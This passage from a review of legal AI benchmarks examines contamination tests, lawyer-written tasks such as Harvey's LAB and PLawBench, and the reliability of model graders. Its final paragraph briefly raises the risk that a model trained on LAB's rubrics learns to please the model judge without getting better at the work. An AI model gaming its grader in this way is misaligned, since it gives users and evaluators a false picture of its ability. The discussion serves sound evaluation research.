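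The tax-bill items help test this because they contain no claim to reject. When both facts and rules changed, average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 58% to 50% on the tax bills and from 93% to 78% on the yes-or-no items. GPT-5 lost 6 points on the tax bills and 25 on the yes-or-no items. The narrow margins therefore probably explain much of the headline fall. They can't explain the loss on the tax bills, which is more plausibly due to memory, though the new calculations may also have been slightly harder.

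The items with changed rules and unchanged facts are harder to interpret, because narrow margins and memory could each explain GPT-5's fall. For these items, the team kept the original claims and let the program decide whether they were still true. GPT-5 fell to 85% here too. The team had not deliberately made the margins narrow, but the changes to the statute were small, so an old claim could easily become false by a small amount. If Dana's rate rises to 30%, the old figure of $5,527 is wrong by less than 3%. Memory would also do the most damage on these items, because the question is word for word the same and only the answer has changed.

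Neither explains why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which calculate well, did worse than GPT-4.1 when both facts and rules changed. If calculation were the only difficulty, GPT-5 should have easily beaten GPT-4.1, because it got 74% of the changed tax bills right and GPT-4.1 only 32%. GPT-4o's steady 80% is also odd for a model that could calculate only one tax bill in ten. A model that rejected most claims without calculating would look equally steady if most of the new claims were false, so GPT-4o's score is weak evidence that an uncontaminated model copes well with new numbers.

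Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models the same 500 questions, drawn from real disputes. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 sometimes gave different answers about which party should win, even with the randomness setting at zero. A perturbation test should therefore also rerun the unchanged questions to measure how much scores vary on their own.

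Testing many models makes chance results more likely. *MathConstruct* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, compared 12 models on its original problems and on versions reworded by GPT-4o. One model fell by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6, but the fall was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested 12 models on seven changed versions, which makes 84 comparisons. GPT-5's 25-point fall on 100 items is far too large to be chance, but its 6-point fall on the tax bills might be.

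### Invented case names

In CaseHOLD, models must match a passage from a judgment with the holding of a case it cites. A model might do this by recognising the cited case and ignoring the passage. To test this, Arvin had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every passage in the test set with fictitious names and citations, leaving the legal discussion unchanged.

In one passage about moving a lawsuit to federal court, the rewrite changed *In re Allstate* to *In re Nationwide*, *Harmon v. OKI Systems* to *Taylor v. XYZ Corp*, and the Fifth Circuit to the Sixth, along with the volume and page numbers. The typical rewrite altered about 10% of the text. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and it gave the same answer as before to 88% of the questions. Arvin considers this reassuring but not conclusive.

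The 12% of answers that changed amount to roughly 640 questions. The score hardly moved, so many of the changes must have been from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. That looks more like the instability Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found than like a model losing its memory of a case.

Demir repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models and two new versions of the items. One removed the cited case's citation from the passage. The other removed the passage and left only the citation, so the model was given something like "*In re Bernal*, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)" and five holdings. Demir started from 500 random items, had GPT-6 Luna invent the new names, and dropped 94 items whose rewrites failed automatic checks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining 406 for six of the ten models. Guessing would score 20%.

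| Model | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

All ten models scored lower with invented names, by between 0.5 and 5.7 points. On 406 items, a drop of two or three points for one model could be chance, but the effect is probably real because every model's score fell. Clumsy rewriting may explain some of the drop.

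The last column shows that models have learned a great deal of case law. Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the citation. A few of those answers may have come from clues in the citation, since a name like *United States v. Wright-Barker* suggests a criminal case. But GPT-4o-mini had the same clues and got only 34.7%, so they can't explain most of Gemini's score.

Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but don't depend on it, which is true in the sense that they can manage without it. Gemini scored 83.5% without the citation and 74.4% without the passage, so it could often reach the answer from either one alone. A small drop in score after the names change therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the original names when it had them.

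Changing the names also leaves most of the item intact. The legal discussion around the gap is the same, and the correct option is still the court's own sentence, so a model that had trained on the judgment could complete the passage from the surrounding words. Demir notes that the checks can't rule out that models saw these passages in training.

The citation-only test has the opposite weakness. It can't show where a model's knowledge came from. The model might have trained on the cited opinion, on other judgments that summarise it, or on CaseHOLD itself. Breaking down the results by court might help identify the source. Dahl and colleagues found that older models performed best on appeals cases from the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, the first three of which are especially influential. If citation-only scores followed the same pattern, the likely source would be general training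 text about well-known cases. A model that had memorised the benchmark file should do about equally well on cases from every court.

### Common, rare and invented rules

Rules of law also differ in how often they appear in training data. Each US state makes much of its own law, and on many questions most states follow one rule and a few follow another. Doyle and Tucker used these disagreements as a natural experiment in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

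Doyle and Tucker chose three areas of law: damages, hearsay (second-hand statements offered as evidence) and noncompete agreements, which stop employees from working for a rival after they leave. For each area they compared a majority rule, a minority rule and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The prompt asked the model to answer as a legal expert sitting an exam, stated one of the rules and gave a short set of facts. They wrote the facts so that the outcome was certain under each rule and depended on which rule applied.

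Suppose a hairdresser signs an agreement not to open a competing salon within a mile for a year, and then opens one across the street. Most states enforce such an agreement if its terms are reasonable, so the employer would probably win. California would not enforce it, so the hairdresser would win there. An invented rule might make it enforceable only if the hairdresser had worked at the salon for more than five years. Each rule is easy to apply once the model has it in the prompt.

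Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with invented rules in between. This fits neither of two expected patterns. A model that reasons from the rule it is given should do equally well on all three, while a model that relies on familiarity should do best on the majority rule and worst on the invented one, which it has never seen.

They conclude from this that performance on a legal task may depend on how closely it resembles the training data, and that a common rule may interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it. The second idea explains why an invented rule would be easier to apply than a real minority rule. The training data contains many pages about the issue that a minority rule addresses, and most of them state the opposite result. An invented rule is less likely to lead the model to draw on those pages, although it may also contradict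 the majority rule.

The result matters in practice because minority rules are the law for millions of people. A model that drifts towards the majority rule would give wrong advice to clients in states that follow a minority rule, and a benchmark made mostly of majority-rule questions would miss the error. Doyle and Tucker recommend testing models with invented rules, because models can't have memorised them and law professors already use them in exams.

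The evidence is thin, however. Each area has only 8 to 12 fact patterns, so one more mistake moves a model's score in that area by 8 to 12.5 points. Using the same facts under each rule controls for the difficulty of the facts, but the rules themselves can still differ in difficulty. With only three areas, an unusually wordy minority rule on hearsay could produce much of the gap. More fact patterns wouldn't fix that, so the study needs more rules.

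A larger experiment from outside law found the same kind of interference in recent models. In atomic chess, every capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* uses 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a blunder in atomic chess. On these positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning effort reduced the gap. The ratios would be smaller on positions not chosen this way, but they show that telling a model a new rule doesn't always stop it from applying a familiar one.

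### Asking about a doctrine without naming it

The largest reported fall in scores on bar-style questions comes from Reddy M and Karmakar, who had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, including professional law. One version paraphrased the question in entirely different words. The other, which they call indirect reference, described the key things in the question without naming them. For example, a question about the parol evidence rule might ask instead about the doctrine that limits the use of earlier conversations to change a signed contract.

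Six models then answered all three versions. Their average accuracy on the law questions fell 19.8 points, from 63.5% with the original wording to 43.7% with indirect reference. Accuracy fell by the same amount on ethics questions but by only 2.1 points on history questions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models' scores on MMLU's law questions largely reflect familiarity with particular phrasings.

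The sample is tiny, with about 17 questions per subject. The percentages for law fit a drop from 61 to 42 correct answers out of 96, which would be 16 questions put to six models. All six models got the same reworded questions, so if GPT-4o's rewording made three of them unanswerable, that could account for up to 18 of the 19 lost answers.

Indirect wording is also likely to make questions harder in itself, because the model has to work out which doctrine a question means before applying it, as a law student would. Reddy M and Karmakar didn't give the new versions to people, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall. Scores on history questions held up under the same rewording, but a historical event is usually easy to identify from a description, whereas law depends on exact terms. The instructions for rewording SARA banned any change to words like "taxpayer" and "dependent" because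 a near-synonym can have a different legal meaning.

The study reports an average fall of 7.0 points in its table of results by model but 11.5 in its table by subject, because the two tables give different averages for the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in how the team ran the model or read its answers. GPT-4o's score did not fall with indirect reference and rose 8.9 points with paraphrase, perhaps because it had written the new versions itself.

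Reddy M and Karmakar say that the fall in law matches the subject's high exposure on the web, but the match depends on grouping law with other professional subjects, where accounting had the highest rate. The fall could also reflect ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal texts, describes an earlier experiment in which Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios, and the models' answers varied with the wording, in ways that differed from model to model. A model's answers could vary like this even if it had never seen the scenarios.

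In a separate experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to write it. On average, 45.8% of the attempts shared at least half their words with the hidden option, and 14.2% matched it exactly. A model can partly reconstruct a hidden option without having seen the question before, because the options in a bar question often mirror each other, as in "Yes, because the contract was in writing" and "No, because the contract was not in writing". The exact matches are better evidence of memory, though the paper doesn't report results for law separately.

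### Why the results differ

Even if the five studies were flawless, their results would not all agree, because they test for different things a model may have learned. The *Marsh* case shows how a model can learn one of these things without another.

A model that has memorized the benchmark question about Marsh, along with its answer "yes", will still say "yes" after a researcher changes the facts so that Marsh was an independent contractor. Changing the numbers in SARA tests for this kind of memorization. Renaming Marsh or paraphrasing the question mostly doesn't, because "yes" is still correct.

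A model may be able to state what the court held because its training data included the judgment. The citation-only test measures this directly. Such recall inflates a score only when the question is meant to test whether the model can work out the answer from the facts.

**Favouring a common rule.** A model that has never come across Marsh or the benchmark may still have learned how most states classify workers paid by the basket. If Marsh worked in a state where seasonal pickers always count as contractors, the model may call him an employee even with that state's rule in the prompt. Replacing the names does not reveal this, so the researcher has to change the rule, as Doyle and Tucker did.

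When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the tax rates, a model that got the new answer wrong might have remembered SARA's old answer or fallen back on the familiar rates. The second mistake does happen, since models in the earlier experiment sometimes quoted a statute's old wording after one word was changed. The version that changes the facts but keeps the original rules separates the two explanations better, because the familiar rates are then correct. GPT-5 still lost 13 points on it, though the narrow margins in the false claims may explain some of that.

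These effects also need different remedies. New items solve the first problem but not the third, since a model that leans towards the majority rule will still get a new question about a minority rule wrong. Judgments issued after a model's training cutoff solve the second, unless earlier stages of the dispute were public. To solve the third, a benchmark builder has to include rare or invented rules on purpose and report the score on them separately.

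Four additions would make perturbation tests easier to interpret, though none of the five studies combined them. Researchers could have lawyers answer the changed questions to see whether the changes made them harder. They could rerun the original questions to measure noise, and make the false answers equally far from the truth in the old and new versions. They could also test the same changes on an open model after searching its training data and finding no trace of the benchmark. If that model's score fell as far as GPT-5's did, the cause would have to be the new questions.

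## Tasks written by practising lawyers

Lawyers can write new questions instead of altering old ones, and keep them off the web so that no model has been trained on the answers. They can also choose tasks closer to their own work than an exam question or a paragraph from a judgment. But their time is expensive, and the questions are protected from contamination only while they stay private.

### LegalBench

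LegalBench is the best-known attempt to put lawyers in charge of a benchmark. After a public call for tasks in August 2022, Guha and colleagues assembled 162 tasks from 36 collections of text. Some tasks reuse published datasets, and others use data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research but never released. Contributors wrote the rest for LegalBench, including short items on hearsay.

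Six published datasets supply at least 113 of LegalBench's tasks (70%), including 38 from CUAD's contract clauses, 34 from merger agreements, 16 from posts on a legal-advice forum and two from SARA. Guha and colleagues often changed the format. In CUAD, for example, models had to find clauses in long contracts, while LegalBench turns each type of clause into a separate yes-or-no task. The new format gives little protection against contamination, because a model trained on CUAD's files has already trained on each clause with its label, and the new task requires only the label.

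Guha and colleagues knew of the risk of item exposure and listed which tasks had been published before, which were original but already online, and which had never been online. In 2023, a model's scores on the third group were fairly safe from this risk. But the team then posted LegalBench on GitHub, so the training data of any later model could include the lawyers' new items too.

The top scores have also bunched together. Vals AI, which tests models, keeps a LegalBench leaderboard. On 1 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which costs about a thirtieth as much per word of input, was 38th with 84.07%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from March 2025, was about four points behind the leader. A law firm can still use LegalBench to identify a weak model, but would learn little from it when choosing among the leading ones.

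### A client's files and a short instruction

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that earlier tests, including LegalBench and LEXam, cover only short pieces of reasoning. LAB tests agents, which are models that can open files, run commands and write documents over many steps. Each task gives the agent a folder of documents about one client matter and an instruction of about fifty words, phrased as a partner would write it to a junior lawyer.

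One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The folder holds eight important contracts, mixed with papers that may not matter, such as an annual report. Some contracts give the other side new rights if Crestview is sold. The agent has to find those provisions, judge how much each threatens the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues planted in the documents. For one criterion, the agent must point out that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. For another, it must calculate the total financial exposure.

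LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Its builders divided real matters that practising lawyers had handled into the jobs a junior lawyer would get. They also developed a "document and scenario generation pipeline" to produce tasks in bulk, so lawyers probably didn't write all of the documents.

A language model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and a task counts as complete only if all are passed. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

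Harvey published these tasks but keeps another 120 private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* gives results for 44 models on the private set as of 19 November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon came first and completed 27.08% of the tasks, although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.25% and met 94.6% of the criteria.

### Why the two kinds of score don't compare

Gemini 4 Argon scores 88.3% on LegalBench and 27.08% on LAB, but the scores aren't directly comparable. A LegalBench item usually asks for one decision, while a LAB task has dozens of criteria and a model fails the task if it misses one. A model that met each criterion 96.3% of the time, with its misses spread at random, would complete only about 10% of tasks with 60 criteria (0.963^60). Gemini 4 Argon did better than that because its misses were concentrated in some tasks.

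The length of the rubric therefore strongly affects the result. If misses were random, a model that met 98% of criteria would complete 67% of tasks with 20 criteria but only 30% of tasks with 60.

Guessing widens the difference, because 112 of LegalBench's 162 tasks are yes-or-no questions, while a LAB task can't be completed by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that could answer 76% correctly and guessed the rest would score 88% on average.

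Bar exams are an imperfect proxy for legal work, but they come with human scores, whereas Grupen and colleagues give no pass rate for lawyers on LAB. A draft fails a LAB task if it misses any one criterion, and the criteria include formatting choices and severity ratings as well as missed risks. A good junior lawyer's first draft might also miss one point in 60, and a partner would normally send it back with a comment. A model with a 27% pass rate may therefore still write useful drafts. A 96% criteria rate can overstate their quality, though, because the missing 4% may include the point that matters most to the client.

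Thomson Reuters (2026), which competes with Harvey and has its own benchmark, CoCoBench, argues that a score based only on pass-or-fail criteria can hide failures that an experienced lawyer would notice, such as a citation to a real case that doesn't support the point. This can happen if no criterion checks what the case says. LAB's marking can therefore be too strict about small omissions and too lenient about errors that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

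### Clients who tell the story badly

Each LAB task starts with a competent instruction from a partner, whereas tasks in *PLawBench*, built mainly by researchers at Alibaba, start from the client. Its 39 legal experts, who were practising lawyers and doctoral students, drew on Chinese judgments, records of consultations and difficult cases that law firms had selected. They rewrote these to include vague questions, emotional accounts and missing facts. A client may say that someone "defrauded" her, for example, when the facts don't amount to criminal fraud.

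The benchmark has 750 case analyses, 60 consultations and 40 drafting tasks, with about 12,500 criteria in total. Unlike LAB, it gives partial credit, so a score is the share of available points a model earned.

GPT-5.2 came first of 24 models with 69.67%, but most of its lead probably comes from a copying error. Its drafting average is given as 68.58, although its scores on the two kinds of document were 58.25 and 63.42, and an average can't be higher than both. The 68.58 and 63.42 seem to have been swapped. Swapping them back lowers GPT-5.2's total to about 68.1, barely ahead of GPT-5's 67.76.

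The detailed scores are more informative than the ranking. On case analyses, most models earned over 75% of the points for stating the facts, but even the best, Claude Opus 4.5, earned only 53.6% for citing the right statutes. Some models cited repealed laws. When drafting for plaintiffs, models often followed the client's instructions without checking whether the client had the right to sue or had chosen the right court. An exam question would rarely reveal this mistake, because the examiner has normally chosen a sensible claim and a suitable court.

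### Noticing what the client left out

SG-LegalClarify, which the company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced in November 2026, tests whether a model asks for missing facts before it answers a legal question (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). For example, if a driver asks what penalty he faces for speeding on a Singapore expressway, the model should first ask about his type of vehicle, his speed and the demerit points he already has, because the penalty depends on them.

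Lawyers qualified in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which leave out necessary facts. Each of those 760 also has a version that includes the facts, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. A model can question a simulated user before it answers. Three language models mark the answers against 12,546 criteria written by experts.

The twin scenarios are the most useful part of the design because they show both when models fail to ask for missing facts and when they ask unnecessary questions. A model that always asked a question would do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. Without web search, the 19 models asked nothing in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones.

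Even when a model had web search and asked about every missing fact, only 55.6% of the answers reached the correct conclusion, while 32.1% reached a wrong one and the rest reached none. Models were particularly weak at recalling the law, meeting only 56.5% of the criteria for it even when they could search. The best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without search and 77.8% with it.

*LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil consultations, also suggests that questioning a client is a separate skill. It told models to ask for missing details and counted a consultation as successful if at least one request in two rounds was relevant and answerable. The specialised legal model LegalOne-8B did worse than most general models on this, although it did relatively well on another *LexPilot* task. *LexPilot* measures only whether a model can ask a good question, while SG-LegalClarify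 also measures whether it can tell when to ask one. Both are easier than a real interview, where a client may misremember a fact or hide it.

### Professors comparing answers blind

All these tests depend on experts deciding in advance what a good answer contains. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts which of two answers they preferred. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law that students might ask after class, along with their own answers. They then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

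The professors preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to students, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The AI systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Both were already a generation old when the study appeared in May 2026.

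This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law to students at least as well as most professors in short written answers. Gemini's polish may have helped, since *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, reports that human graders give higher marks to longer answers and to legal jargon. But polish is unlikely to explain the difference in harmful answers, because the professors were judging their own subject. The AI systems did only about as well as the best professor in the group, so the result partly reflects how much the professors' answers varied.

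The study is much weaker evidence about legal practice. Its questions came from first-year contracts, which textbooks cover thoroughly, and a student's question after class involves no client and no file to read. The number of comparisons also makes the sample look larger than it is, because they all involve the same 40 questions and 16 judges. And a preference shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough for a client to rely on.

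### Do models rank alike?

If public tests ranked models in the same order as lawyer-written ones, a firm could use the cheaper public tests to choose a model. Five models appear in both Vals AI's LAB results and the top 38 of its LegalBench leaderboard.

| Model | LegalBench, accuracy | LAB, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 27.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% | 12.08% |
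| Kimi K3 | 86.21% | 12.92% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% | 14.58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% | 18.33% |

Gemini 4 Argon is first on both tests, and the other four models are in reverse order. The rank correlation is zero, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. But those four models' LegalBench scores are within three points of each other, and their LAB scores differ by at most eight tasks out of 120, so much of this reversal could be chance. The table shows only that small differences on LegalBench don't predict small differences on LAB.

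PLawBench's ranking of models is closer to LegalBench's, although PLawBench tests Chinese law. Five models appear in both sets of results, and in both, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rank above Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Again, the differences are small, and some of the models ran with different settings.

Results on LAB can also differ between runs. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first of 28 models, with 14.2% of 120 private tasks completed. In Vals AI's run four months later, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5% and came 37th of 44. Newer competitors explain some of the fall in rank but not the lower pass rate. The two companies used different software to run the models and different models to mark the answers, and Harvey corrected the private tasks between the two runs.

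Harvey and Fireworks AI trained a model, Tenet, from Kimi K3 for long legal tasks. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, and its scores on tests of legal knowledge did not fall significantly. If those scores also did not rise much, then LAB measures something that knowledge tests barely capture, perhaps the ability to work through a long file without missing anything. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

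### What these tests cost

Each item in *PLawBench* took about three hours of expert work, or roughly 2,550 hours for all 850, while CaseHOLD's questions took almost no lawyers' time. Builders can get more from each hour of expert work. Scale's lawyers turned 760 questions into 1,520 scenarios by adding back the missing facts, and Harvey used software to help create its documents. A rubric can also be reused for every later model, whereas human markers have to start again with each one.

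Gemini 4 Argon's pass rate on LAB was measured on only 120 tasks, so its true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 36%, a range that includes the scores of the next seven models. The private set averages five tasks per practice area, too few for a firm to learn which model is best at, for example, energy law. Still, 120 tasks are enough to separate a model that completes 27% from one that completes 5%, and grading against the criteria adds thousands of smaller judgments. A much larger sample wouldn't make LegalBench's leading models much easier to tell apart, because they really do score about the same.

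Language models can be unreliable graders. In the Polish study by Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that the official committee failed. LAB also uses models as graders, and it passes a response only if every criterion is met, so a single grading mistake can fail good work. If a grader wrongly rejected 1 in 100 criteria that had been met, a perfect memo with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time.

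Human graders are not very consistent either. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging graders, the average of three professors would have a reliability of about 0.81. In a German mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

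The best way to improve a model judge's grading is to ask it narrower questions. Nagl finds that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between model judges and human graders more than anything else. Checking whether a memo mentions a particular licence is easier than marking the whole memo out of 100, as GPT-4o had to do in Poland. But a grader using a rubric can penalise a sound answer that the rubric's writer did not expect. German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, and Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on such solutions.

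PLawBench checked its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, against three human experts on a sample of at least 10% of the questions. The judge's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultations. This is good evidence that it ranks answers much as experts do. But a judge that gave every answer ten points too many would have the same correlations, so they are little help in telling whether a score of 68% is too generous. Gemini 3 Pro also marked its own answers.

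**Private tasks.** Keeping tasks private stops outside lawyers from finding mistakes in them. Harvey's private set contained 17 criteria that nobody could satisfy, which Harvey later removed. Under the all-or-nothing rule, these criteria could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) impossible to complete.

Harvey's partial solution is to publish 1,250 tasks and let outside companies run the private ones. Scale plans to publish only a subset of SG-LegalClarify. An audit of the public tasks can reveal recurring flaws in how the builders write rubrics, but it can't find a particular mistake in a private task. The private tasks may also not stay private for long, since testing a commercial model on them sends them to its developer.

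Some benchmark builders also sell legal AI. Harvey has a stake in which models do well on LAB, especially since it introduced its own model, Harvey Tenet. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers and that Tenet is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product. Eight of the 24 models in PLawBench are Alibaba's own.

Neither company seems to have tilted the results in an obvious way. Alibaba's best model scored below several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Harvey launched LAB without a ranking of its own, and other companies produced the two rankings described here. A subtler bias could come from the choice of tasks, because a company that builds software for large law firms will test what those firms do. Grupen and colleagues modelled LAB on how large firms assign and review work, so a legal-aid office that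 mostly helps tenants facing eviction would need a different test.

Using the same rubrics for testing and training is also risky. Grupen and colleagues suggest that developers can use LAB's criteria as rewards when they train agents. Nagl warns that training can teach a model what a model judge prefers, and that the judge can then reward it for this, so a model trained on LAB's criteria might learn to satisfy the judge without getting better at the work. Harvey could check this by having lawyers who have not seen the rubrics compare Tenet's memos with Kimi K3's, without knowing which model wrote which.
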